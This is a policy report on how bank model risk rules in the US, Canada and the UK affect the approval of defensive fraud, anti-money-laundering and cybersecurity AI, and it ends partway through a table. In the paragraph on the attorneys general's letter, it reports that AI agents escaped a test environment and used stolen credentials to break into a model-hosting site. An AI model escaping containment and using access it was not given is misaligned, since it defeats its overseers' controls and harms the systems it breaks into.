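# When model risk governance slows defensive AI more than it reduces risk

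## How does a bank approve a defensive AI model?

Banks use statistical and AI models to price loans, plan their capital and catch criminals. Model risk management is the set of policies, reviews and monitoring meant to prevent harm from models that are wrong or used for jobs they do not fit. Its central step is a check, normally before first use, by people who did not build the model. From 2011 until April 2026, US banks worked under guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The agencies then replaced that guidance, as the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

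Defensive AI detects or stops fraud, financial crime or cyberattacks, or finds and fixes software flaws. Much of it goes through the same review as a credit model. But a delay in reviewing a credit model mostly loses the bank some business, while thieves keep stealing as a better fraud model waits for approval.

Consider a hypothetical bank whose fraud model does not detect a new kind of account takeover, in which a criminal logs in as a customer and spends the customer's money. The bank's data scientists have a replacement that catches more of these thefts in tests on past payments. The independent review is unfinished, and nobody yet knows why the new model flags a surprising number of people who have just moved house. If those flags are mistaken, switching today will cause honest customers' cards to be declined, but while the bank waits, other customers will lose money to thefts the new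 model could have caught.

Bankers complain about this bind in general terms. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House science office that documentation and validation before release can cause unwarranted delays for even the lowest-risk AI models. It was asking for lighter review of such models and named no bank or model as an example, though it also called the existing guidance a sound foundation. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in November 2024 that customers would suffer if regulation were not receptive to using AI against fraud, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman* (2024). The Bank Policy Institute (2025), a lobby group for large banks, notes that Americans reported more than $16 billion in fraud losses to the FBI for 2024, more than double the level three years earlier. That total overstates any losses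 caused by slow model review, since it includes scams that no bank model would have stopped.

### The basic terms

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A fraud score between 0 and 1 is such an estimate. A fixed rule like "hold every transfer above $5,000 to a new payee" is not a model, because no such theory underlies it. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Even an accurate model of card fraud can do damage if someone uses it on business wire transfers.

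Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. It is part of a broader practice of criticism called effective challenge, which requires objective experts with enough knowledge to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to force a change.

A model's materiality determines how closely reviewers examine it. Materiality combines exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, with purpose, meaning what the bank uses the output for. A model that scores every card payment ranks high, while one that forecasts call centre queues ranks low. Materiality measures the damage a model could do if it failed, but not the damage that continues without it. The fraud model a bank needs most is therefore also likely to get the most demanding review.

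### From proposal to monitoring

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027 and divides the work among an owner, a developer, a reviewer, an approver and a user. One team may fill several of these roles, but the review has to be independent of development. The hypothetical bank's model would move through these roles roughly as follows.

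The owner, here the head of card fraud, starts with a written proposal: what the model is for, which payments it covers, and what happens at each score. The bank gives it a provisional risk rating and enters it in an inventory of models. This step is meant to catch a mistaken purpose, such as a model that predicts disputed payments when the bank wanted to predict stolen accounts. (Customers dispute payments for many reasons.)

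The developers then collect data, choose a method and test the result. A standard precaution is to train the model on data from one period and test it on data from a later one, which exposes a model that has memorised old cases instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Fraud data need extra scrutiny. Chandrakant Maheshwari, lead model validator at Flagstar Bank, observed in ProSight's *Fraud Model Validation Gets Tougher in the AI Era* that confirmed fraud cases are few and may already be out of date.

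The developers also document the model's data, assumptions, tests and known limits, along with any expert judgment that shaped it. The reviewer can only check assumptions that are written down, and the bank needs the record to run the model after its developers leave. Some of the documentation is probably just paperwork.

The next step is validation, which Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) describe from experience in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*. Reviewers ask whether the data are complete and accurate, whether each input has a sensible relation to the outcome, and whether the design suits the task. They compare the model's outputs with what happened, look for groups of cases where it does badly, and test whether small changes to the inputs cause large changes in the scores. The typical error at this stage is a good average that hides poor results for one group. At the hypothetical bank,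 that group is the house-movers. Overall results look excellent, and only a breakdown by customer type shows the problem.

The reviewers return their findings with a recommendation on approval. Suppose the developers then discover that the model treats any new delivery address as strong evidence of an account takeover. They add data on how long the customer has held the account, retrain the model and test it again. The reviewers must also review this change, because fixing the results for one group of customers can easily worsen them for another.

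A senior approver, often a committee, decides whether the model's remaining risk is acceptable for its intended use. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if the bank has safeguards to compensate, or if those responsible can justify the use. The US agencies likewise allow a bank to use a model before validation ends if the business need is urgent and suitable controls are in place.

After approval, technology staff connect the model to the live payment system and test it there, looking for differences from the development environment. For example, address changes might appear instantly in the development data but reach the live system overnight, so the model could miss a change for most of a day. The model must also be fast enough. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022) studied a card system in which a model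 that acts during a payment has about a tenth of a second to do so.

The owner then monitors the model for drift, the loss of accuracy as behaviour changes. Sudjianto and Zhang distinguish data drift, where the inputs change (more customers pay by phone, for example), from concept drift, where the same inputs come to indicate a different outcome. To tell the two apart, they match new cases with similar old ones and compare the model's errors on each. If the errors differ, concept drift has occurred. Fraudsters cause concept drift on purpose. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that, until outcomes arrive, concept drift is detectable only when the inputs also shift. A thief who imitates ordinary shopping therefore gives very little warning.

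Banks usually respond to drift by retraining the model, and this is the step where the approval process burdens defensive models most. OSFI lists changes to a model's algorithms or parameters among the events that should prompt another review. The depth of that review depends on the model's risk rating, but a bank that retrains often to keep up with criminals will have to review its models often. Internal audit checks whether the whole process is rigorous and does not normally repeat the validation.

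### Missed attacks and false positives

A fraud model can fail by letting a fraudulent payment through or by flagging a legitimate one (a false positive). The counts below are invented for illustration and assume 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, at a bank that holds each flagged payment for an analyst to review.

| Outcome | Current model | New model | Who bears the cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
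| Fraud flagged | 60 | 75 | The bank, in analysts' time |
| Fraud missed | 40 | 25 | The customer, the bank or both |
| Genuine payment flagged | 300 | 500 | The customer and the merchant, plus analysts' time |
| Genuine payment passed | 99,600 | 99,400 | Nobody |

The new model stops 15 more thefts but inconveniences 200 more honest customers, about 13 for each extra theft stopped. It is also less accurate overall, classifying 99.48% of payments correctly, compared with 99.66% for the current model. However, a model that flagged nothing would be more accurate than either, at 99.9%. Validators therefore look at recall, the share of fraud that the model catches (60% for the current model, 75% for the new one), and precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent (about 17% and 13%).

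Real systems usually have more than one threshold. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a bank that approves payments with low scores, sends those with middling scores to an analyst and blocks those with high scores. The bank can set one limit on the share of fraud among approved payments and another on the share of genuine payments among blocked ones. Banks tend to favour precision in models that block payments immediately, because declining a genuine payment annoys the customer. Nguyen and colleagues note that a large part of fraud is left to slower checks afterwards.

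A bank that holds a suspicious payment risks liability under consumer protection law, the Bank Policy Institute argues. If the bank lets the payment through, it risks the loss itself and blame for weak controls. The group wants legal protection for banks that hold payments in good faith, so it has a reason to stress the first risk. Still, banks do face this conflict, and a faster review would not remove it.

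### Fraud, money laundering and cyberattacks

How much a reviewer can learn about these errors depends on what the model is defending against. In fraud, the attacker is usually an outsider who steals from the bank or its customers over minutes to days. The bank usually learns of a missed theft because the customer complains, so validators have confirmed losses to test the model against.

The confirmation that a transaction was or was not fraud comes late, though, and this gap is called the label delay. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, investigators blocked only about 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and they took a week to ten days to block the large majority. The record is also incomplete, because the bank may never find out whether a payment the model blocked was genuine. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation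 Under Delayed Labels* (2026) identifies this dependence of labels on the model's own decisions as a source of bias in measured performance.

Label delay puts a hard limit on what any review can establish. Suppose the bank knows the outcome of every payment up to ten days ago and of none since. That record is consistent with a world in which every payment approved since then was genuine, and equally with one in which every payment was fraudulent. Deng proves the general version: without some assumption about how the unseen outcomes behave, no procedure can guarantee today's error rate. Deng's solution is to audit payments at random, wait for the results, and let the model act alone only where

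upper bound on audited error rate + (allowance for change per day × average age of the evidence) ≤ the bank's limit.

If the limit is 0.5% and the allowance is 0.02 percentage points a day, audits that are ten days old would have to put the error rate below 0.3%. In simulations on three public datasets, with the allowance set to zero, the rule let the model handle between 67% and 84% of cases alone. Auditing few cases delayed that permission, while auditing many eventually used up the analysts' time. This trade-off applies to any bank that postpones a decision to gather more evidence, because the earlier evidence ages while it waits.

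Money-laundering models are harder to validate than fraud models. The launderer is typically a customer of the bank, with an account and a plausible history, and the suspicious pattern may take months or years to form. When a model misses it, the money moves and nobody complains. Maheshwari told ProSight that banks can back-test fraud models against confirmed losses but cannot do the same with money-laundering models. *Navigating the Complexity of Models and Model Validation in Financial Crimes* (Aylmer, 2025) draws the same distinction, but it reports a lecture by Maheshwari and so adds little independent support.

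Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management*, a 2025 survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, provides better support. When asked about validating financial crime models, 57% cited difficulty in measuring performance. Validators can count false positives by following up alerts. They look for missed laundering by manually investigating a small sample of cases that almost triggered an alert, but this will not find a launderer who stayed well below the threshold. A reviewer who asks for proof that a new anti-money-laundering model catches more crime may therefore be asking for evidence that validators could not produce even with more time.

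In the same survey, Deloitte found that 69% of the banks used models for money laundering, fraud detection or customer checks, but only 44% had brought such models under their model risk management. If both figures refer to all the banks surveyed, at least a quarter were running these models outside the formal process, so formal model review does not explain delays to new models at those banks.

Cybersecurity models fit the comparison less well. The attacker may be a criminal group, a foreign state or an employee, and an intrusion can be over in minutes or go unnoticed for months. Analysts can confirm false alarms, as they can with laundering, but a missed intruder may leave no sign until data turn up for sale or systems stop working. A bank therefore often has to stage attacks on itself to learn what its models miss.

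The formal process may not apply to these tools. Banks have mostly governed AI, including AI that watches for cyber threats, through model risk management and oversight of outside suppliers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*. But software that matches files against a fixed list of known threats is not a model under the US definition. The agencies also left generative AI (which produces text or code) and agentic AI (which takes actions towards a goal) out of their 2026 guidance. A bank that wants an AI agent to find and patch flaws in its software has to decide for itself how many of the steps above to apply.

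## What do bank regulators ask for before a model is used?

Most steps in a bank's model review come from supervisory guidance, which is not law. But US banks treated the main guidance document as close to binding for fifteen years because examiners expected them to follow it. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document was legally a rule. How much regulators slow a defensive model therefore depends partly on the wording of the guidance and partly on how examiners and cautious bankers interpret it.

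### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, replaced a bulletin on validation that the OCC had issued in 2000. The OCC (2011) attributed the wider scope to lessons from the decade in between, when banks started using models for more complex products and new capital rules relied on them. The guidance doesn't mention the 2008 financial crisis, but American Banker's article traces it to the crisis, which is plausible given the timing. According to the article, banks' models had underestimated how far losses would move together, and too few independent people had challenged them.

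Given that history, regulators worry that bankers will trust a bad model too much. The guidance lists two drawbacks of using models: the money spent building them properly, and the harm from decisions based on wrong or misused ones. It does not list the losses that continue before a better model is put into use. The closest it comes is a warning that credit models that lag behind changes in lending standards can lead to costly decisions before anyone notices.

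The agencies asked banks to validate each model before first use, with more rigor for models that could do more harm. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until developers had fixed the problems. Banks were also to review every model at least once a year and to validate any material change before it went live. When developers adjusted a model, they were to compare the old and new versions with actual outcomes, which is slow for a fraud model because the labels arrive late.

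The 2011 text's argument for independent review applies to fraud teams as much as to traders. The agencies warned that people who use a model rarely challenge results that favour them. For example, a head of card fraud whose bonus depends on keeping fraud losses low has little reason to ask why a new model keeps flagging people who have just moved house.

Still, the 2011 guidance did not ban using a model before validation. The staff who controlled model risk could grant temporary exceptions, with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. If data were too scarce for a proper validation, the bank could go ahead as long as it documented the gap, told users and senior managers, and added other controls. So a bank that held back an urgently needed fraud model in 2019 could have released it on these terms. If it didn't, the cause was at least partly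 its own policy or its fear of examiners' objections.

### The 2021 statement on money-laundering systems

Some in the banking industry worried that applying the guidance too mechanically could hold back machine learning in anti-money-laundering and sanctions work, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies answered questions from the industry in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which covered systems that help banks comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

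The agencies acknowledged that such models may need quick adjustments as criminals change their behaviour. A bank could write a policy that allowed less significant changes without revalidation, or revalidate only the components it had changed. It did not have to test a system once for model risk and again for the independent testing that anti-money-laundering compliance involves. The agencies also recognised that validators often lack confirmed outcomes, and that a bank might accept more alerts to get wider coverage.

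If launderers start splitting deposits into smaller amounts to stay under a model's alert threshold, the bank could lower the threshold within days under the 2021 statement and test only that change. Replacing the whole detection algorithm would probably still need validation.

The statement left the underlying law in place. A bank must still have a reasonably designed compliance programme, including internal controls. *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, warned that a regulator could easily find a bank in breach if it ran a monitoring system without appropriate review, testing and validation. That gives a compliance officer a reason to go slowly whatever the guidance allows. If a change causes the bank to miss suspicious activity, an officer who hurried it has to explain why, while one who took longer can at least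 show a complete file.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced both texts. The new guidance, SR 26-2, is shorter and much looser. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually widespread and complex, or that do business outside traditional community banking.

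The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. They can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Another 2026 change, a final rule described by the OCC (2026), narrowed that second ground. Under the rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, is likely to do so if it continues, or is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. In a related bulletin, the OCC (2026) told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

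The 2026 changes reduce the regulatory penalty for using a model too early but don't create one for using it too late. Under these rules, an examiner probably wouldn't take formal action against a large bank for using one fraud model two months early. Action over a two-month delay seems just as unlikely, since few such delays would threaten a large bank's finances.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
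|---|---|---|
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, or cases where data are too scarce | Circumstances such as an urgent business need |
| Controls on early use | Limits on use, a deadline for validation, reports to senior managers | Attention to limitations, information for stakeholders, limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Changes to a model | Validate material changes before they go live | Timing varies with the frequency and scope of changes, among other factors |
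| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Status | All banks should confirm that they conform | No criticism for non-compliance alone |

The clause on early use is short. The agencies' only example of a circumstance that may justify it is "an urgent business need". Sound practice in such a case has three parts. The bank pays greater attention to the model's limitations when it decides whether to use it. It tells the people affected about those limitations, and it chooses suitable controls, for which the agencies suggest limits on use or closer monitoring. (How banks run a model on these terms is a separate question, taken up later.)

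Unlike the 2011 guidance, the new clause lists urgency as a separate reason for using a model before validation is complete, which helps a bank under attack. But it sets no deadline for completing the validation and does not specify who may grant the exception. A bank could therefore keep using a provisional model for a long time without violating the clause.

The agencies don't define "urgent" either. A model to stop a sudden wave of account takeovers that drains customers' savings would surely qualify. A model that catches slightly more of the ordinary fraud a bank sees every week might not, because nothing has changed to make the need urgent. Yet over a year the bank could lose more by delaying the second model than the first. To use the clause sensibly, a bank would have to estimate the losses from waiting, not just ask whether there is an emergency.

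### Fixed rules as a faster route

Under SR 26-2, fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them are not models, so fraud teams can put them into use faster. If a bank learns that thieves are sending money to particular accounts, it can block payments to those accounts the same day without treating the block as a model.

The exclusion has a precedent from 2021, when the agencies told banks that a simple tool that flags transactions above a set value was probably not a model. Its boundary is also unclear. If analysts choose a $5,000 limit because a statistical analysis of past thefts showed that it worked best, the rule is deterministic, but someone could reasonably argue that statistical theory underlies its design. The agencies leave that judgement to the bank.

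Fixed rules are also imprecise. A thief who discovers the $5,000 limit can send $4,900, and an honest customer paying a builder for the first time will trigger the rule. A fast rule can serve as a stopgap while a bank reviews a better model, but it will rarely replace the model.

### Money-laundering models against fraud models

The agencies generally consider in-scope models riskier if they are built to help meet regulatory requirements or to manage a bank's financial risk exposures. These models warrant more comprehensive and rigorous oversight.

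A money-laundering model clearly meets the first description, since the bank runs it to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. A fraud model is less clear. Its main job is to protect the money of the bank and its customers, which a bank could call managing a financial risk exposure, although the phrase fits credit and market risk more naturally. Many fraud models will rank high anyway because they score so many payments. But a bank could decide that a small one, covering a single minor product, is immaterial, and may then do little more than list it, watch its performance and check whether it has become material.

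The rating subjects money-laundering models to a more demanding review, but validators have fewer confirmed outcomes for these models than for any others, so the review has less evidence to draw on. The agencies also withdrew the statement that banks could update these models quickly. The revised guidance does allow the timing and frequency of validation to vary with data limitations and with how often a model changes, so banks probably still have that flexibility. But compliance officers must now argue for it from a general principle, where they could once cite a paragraph about changing criminal behaviour.

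There is still a reasonable case for the stricter rating. A bank has its own reasons to fix a failing fraud model, because customers complain and the bank often loses money. But when a model that detects money laundering fails, the harm falls mostly on strangers, and the bank may even earn fees from the launderer. The legal duty gives the bank a motive it would otherwise lack, and an independent check helps show that the bank has met that duty.

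### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly changing. The guidance does cover ordinary machine learning, including the typical fraud score. For anything outside its scope, the agencies tell banks to determine controls through their own risk management and governance practices. The OCC announced at the time that the agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

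In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Since October 2026, some federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, for what they earlier called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers existing tools and not just hypothetical future ones. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Banks will presumably read it anyway, because it shows them what examiners may ask.

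The OCC's main principle here is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, complexity raises a model's inherent risk, and a deterministic rule may fall outside the guidance however much money it can move.

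Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank may consider before it deploys a system, including whether someone can reverse the system's decisions, how an error would harm customers, how independently the system acts and what it has permission to do. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. It also allows validation to vary in scope, frequency and independence. A system that a supplier updates continuously may need different checks from one that stays the same for a year.

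The hypothetical bank might use two agents. One reads fraud alerts and drafts a note for an analyst, who decides what to do. The other freezes accounts on its own. Under the OCC's principle, the first could go into use with fairly light controls even if it runs on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The second would need strong controls even if it were only ten fixed rules, because a wrongly frozen account can leave someone unable to pay rent. A bank can therefore start using a powerful tool sooner by restricting what the tool may do.

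By the same logic, letting an agent propose a software patch is less dangerous than letting it install one. Morrison Foerster notes that examiners may also treat an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of points an intruder could exploit. An agent that can change a bank's servers is useful to defenders, but an attacker who hijacks it could change those servers too.

The OCC opens the framework by noting that SI can help banks defend against cyber threats and detect fraud. But it suggests scaling controls to the consequences of a tool's failure or misuse, not to the losses that continue without the tool. An examiner who follows the framework closely could rate a badly needed defence as high risk and have no corresponding score for how much the bank needs it.

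### The UK and Canada

The main UK text is *SS1/23* (2023), a set of five principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates banks' financial soundness. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It does not cover a digital bank without that permission, even one that relies heavily on AI to catch fraud. The principles call for independent validation and provide for restrictions on a model's use and the handling of exceptions. A UK bank that wants to use a model early would therefore have to justify it as an exception, much as a US bank did under the 2011 guidance. The same principles apply to models that recalibrate themselves.

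Canada's Guideline E-23 is more explicit about retraining. It expects a bank to obtain approval before it implements a change to a model, and again after each periodic review, according to a summary in Mondaq's *Model Risk Governance for Financial Institutions*. Taken literally, this would rule out a fraud model that updates every night. Institutions raised the problem during the consultation, and OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed.

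A bank might decide that nightly updates to the weights on existing inputs are not material as long as the share of genuine payments flagged stays within a narrow band. Adding a new input, such as the customer's location, would count as material and go to the reviewers. Under such a rule, thirty harmless updates can add up to a very different model. The bank could guard against this by comparing each night's version with the last one that reviewers approved, as well as with the previous night's.

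The revised Canadian guideline will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, once it takes effect. Mondaq's *OSFI Quarterly Release* explains that the older version covers only institutions that take deposits.

US banks have similar freedom under SR 26-2, which sets no threshold for a material change. So how fast a bank can retrain a fraud model probably depends more on its own definition of "material" than on whether it follows US or Canadian rules.

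### The dispute over the 2026 change

Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the new guidance soon after its release. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervisors had over time extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it in unintended ways. The new guidance applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI, and Bowman expects other risk management practices to support banks' use of newer kinds of AI.

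Bowman gave no examples in that speech, but the OCC's record contains one. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that the guidance did not require annual validation. Examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated, if the approach suited the bank's risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. The 2011 text had asked for an annual review, which could simply confirm that the earlier validation was still good enough. In practice, that quick check had become a full yearly validation. The 2021 statement also suggests that the guidance was being read too strictly, since the agencies thought it necessary to say that it was not a template.

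This supports Bowman's claim that people over-read the guidance. It is weaker evidence that the over-reading delayed defensive tools in particular, and some of the breadth was in the original guidance. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that applied statistical or mathematical techniques to produce estimates, and the agencies asked banks to validate every component. An examiner who applied that to a machine-learning fraud model in 2020 was following the guidance as written.

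In July 2026 Bowman extended the argument to international standards. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, that controls should depend on how a bank actually uses AI and whether that use is material, with lighter controls for lower-risk uses. This would speed up approval of an assistant that summarises fraud cases, but it would do much less for a model that blocks payments, because that use is material by any measure.

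The critics partly agree with Bowman. American Banker's opinion article accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to large language models was slowing thoughtful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without providing another. The article argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents, and the bank will have to come up with its own answer. Agents make this harder because the output of one can become the input of the next, so an early mistake can spread through the whole process. The article cites a Deloitte report which found that close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

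The OCC's November framework partly meets this objection by listing the subjects examiners may raise, but it does not specify what would satisfy them. A bank that wants certainty before it deploys a defensive agent may find optional guidance slower to work with than a clear rule. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners are better equipped than the debate suggests. About six weeks before the OCC's framework appeared, he argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that they already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

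A coalition of 26 state and territorial attorneys general wants federal oversight of AI safety testing, which is a different activity from a bank's review of a model before use. They wrote to Congress in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Their letter warns of a potential threat to the financial system, among other things. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), it also asks for government-led responses to incidents and for safety decisions to be made by experienced leaders free from pressure for profit. The attorneys general also want international cooperation on the pace of AI development, and they oppose any federal law that would override state rules.

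*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the attorneys general's letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The attorneys general want closer control over companies that develop AI, while the agencies loosened their guidance for banks that use models, so the two positions don't directly conflict. Congress could require developers to test an agent before release and still let banks decide how to validate it. Better testing by the developer might even shorten the bank's own review, if the bank could see the results.

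### Obligations outside the model guidance

A tool that falls outside SR 26-2 can still wait a long time for approval. If the bank buys it, the rules on third-party risk apply. The agencies' 2021 statement described the usual work as checking the supplier before signing a contract, monitoring both supplier and model afterwards, and planning for when the supplier withdraws the product. For traditional models, SR 26-2 adds that a bank should understand a purchased model's design, data and performance, even though the supplier may keep its code secret. A supplier that won't explain its fraud model can therefore delay the review even if no regulator is involved.

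Bowman called the third-party guidance vague in its scope and application, and said the agencies were working to simplify it. Vague guidance can cause delay, because a purchasing team that cannot tell which documents will satisfy an examiner has good reason to ask the supplier for all of them.

Other laws apply whatever a bank calls its tool. A bank that replaces its money-laundering model with a generative one must still run a reasonably designed compliance programme. Consumer protection law still applies when an AI agent holds a payment, and privacy law may limit the customer data the agent can use. Morrison Foerster notes that using SI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, though it may make a breach harder to detect. Lawyers may therefore need time to review a defensive agent even when model validators have no formal role.

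The bank's own policy may take the longest to change. Under the 2011 guidance, boards or their delegates were to approve detailed validation policies and review them every year, and internal auditors were to verify that staff complied. Those policies stayed in force when the agencies withdrew the guidance. If a bank's policy still forbids using a model before full validation, the fraud team cannot rely on the urgent-need clause until the bank rewrites that policy.

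## How long does review take, and what causes the delay?

The only public estimate of the delay seems to come from the Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' lobby group. In an October 2025 response to a White House request for ideas on AI regulation, the institute argued that applying the 2011 guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). The institute was asking regulators to narrow the guidance, so a high estimate helped its case.

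### The nine-month claim

The "up to nine months" that PYMNTS reports is a maximum, and it would be accurate even if 200 tools each took six weeks and only one took nine months. PYMNTS doesn't report the typical delay, how many banks or tools were involved, or when the nine months start. The starting point matters a lot, because nine months from proposal to release could include seven months of work that the bank would have done anyway.

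It is also unclear whether the nine-month figure concerns defensive tools. It applied to generative or adaptive AI of any kind, so the slowest case could have been an assistant that drafts emails. The institute did name fraud detection and cybersecurity among the uses that supervision was delaying, according to FindKnowDo's summary, *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

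The institute's explanation for the delay fits generative AI better than fraud scores. The institute argued that traditional validation techniques suit models that always return the same output for the same input, which a language model may not do. A validator who can't compare each answer with a known correct one has to invent new tests, which takes time. A typical fraud score gives the same number for the same payment, so this problem mostly doesn't arise. The agencies have since removed generative and agentic AI from the guidance, so the figure describes a process that the guidance no longer calls for with those tools.

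The evidence behind the letter seems to be what members told the institute. Writing to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) quoted a passage from the October letter saying that "some BPI members" had found it hard to deal with examiners who might not appreciate the benefits and risks of particular AI uses. The institute warned that this could make whole organisations hesitant. That is plausible, and the delay would be hard to measure, since a fraud team that expects a dispute with examiners may never propose an AI tool. Still, the evidence is testimony from an unstated number of banks that wanted the rules changed.

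About five weeks before the nine-month letter, the Bank Policy Institute answered another request, this one from the banking agencies, on how to reduce payments fraud. In the executive summary of its response, it asked for authority to hold suspicious payments, legal protection for sharing fraud data, and anti-fraud duties for telecom and social media companies. It also objected there to supervision that focuses on process, but did not mention model validation. If long waits for fraud models were among the banks' main problems, the summary would probably have included them.

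Some bankers also disagree with the institute. When it called for the repeal of the 2011 guidance, senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the idea and asked for consistent supervision and audit instead, Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. These executives have reasons to defend the reviews because they run them, but they are also well placed to know how long a review takes.

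### What the surveys measure

None of the recent industry surveys appears to report how long a validation takes. The closest data come from ProSight (2026), an association for financial risk professionals, which asked banks in its annual survey how often they validate their models. About three in four carry out a full independent validation of their highest-risk models at least every two years, and about 30% never validate their lowest-risk ones. These figures help estimate the workload, but they don't show how long each validation takes.

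The surveys do contain evidence that validation teams are short of capacity. Respondents to ProSight's survey, at banks of all sizes, said they had too few staff. Asked what stopped them from expanding validation, 69% named cost and 55% named talent. Risk.net's 2026 benchmarking study of 44 banks points the same way. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, it reported complaints that validators were spending scarce resources on models of limited importance. The study's overview, *Model Risk*, describes model risk teams taking on a growing AI workload with flat resources. (Managers in most professions would say they need more staff, so these answers deserve some discount.)

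The number of models is growing as well. Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* describes a survey of 79 model risk leaders, run with Risk.net in early 2026. Every bank had more models than two years earlier, and the number had grown by more than half at 17% of investment banks and 9% of retail banks. Banks are also bringing fraud and compliance models, which many once left out, into formal governance. Moody's sells software for managing model inventories, so it gains if banks feel overwhelmed by them, but the trend matches the other surveys' findings.

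ProSight's survey answers on AI make the nine-month claim harder to interpret. Many banks now list AI systems in a separate inventory, and 42% of respondents said they never validate the systems in it. Another 38% only sometimes do. ProSight collected these answers before April 2026, while the old guidance still applied. So at many banks, formal validation can't have delayed a generative tool, though an AI committee or a security review might have. The institute's case is stronger for cybersecurity, since most banks (81%) keep cybersecurity models and tools in the model inventory, and 72% validate the models at least most of the time.

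No government audit or academic study appears to have timed bank validations either, so it is impossible to tell from public evidence whether a fraud model typically waits three weeks or five months. Banks could probably answer this from their own records, since their inventory or workflow systems should hold the dates when a developer submitted a model, a reviewer opened it and an approver signed it off. The median wait for each risk tier, with defensive models listed separately, would be much more useful than a maximum.

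### Where the time goes

Suppose the hypothetical bank takes nine months to get its new fraud model from a finished design to live payments. The bank would need some of that time even without the guidance, so the guidance causes only the rest of the delay. The table divides the nine months by stage. Its last column is a judgement, since good data on the split don't seem to exist.

| Stage | What takes the time | How much the model guidance adds |
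|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Developers record data, assumptions and tests | Some: the bank would keep a record anyway, but probably a shorter one |
| Waiting | The file sits until a reviewer is free | Some, indirectly: the guidance creates demand for reviews, while the bank sets staffing and priorities |
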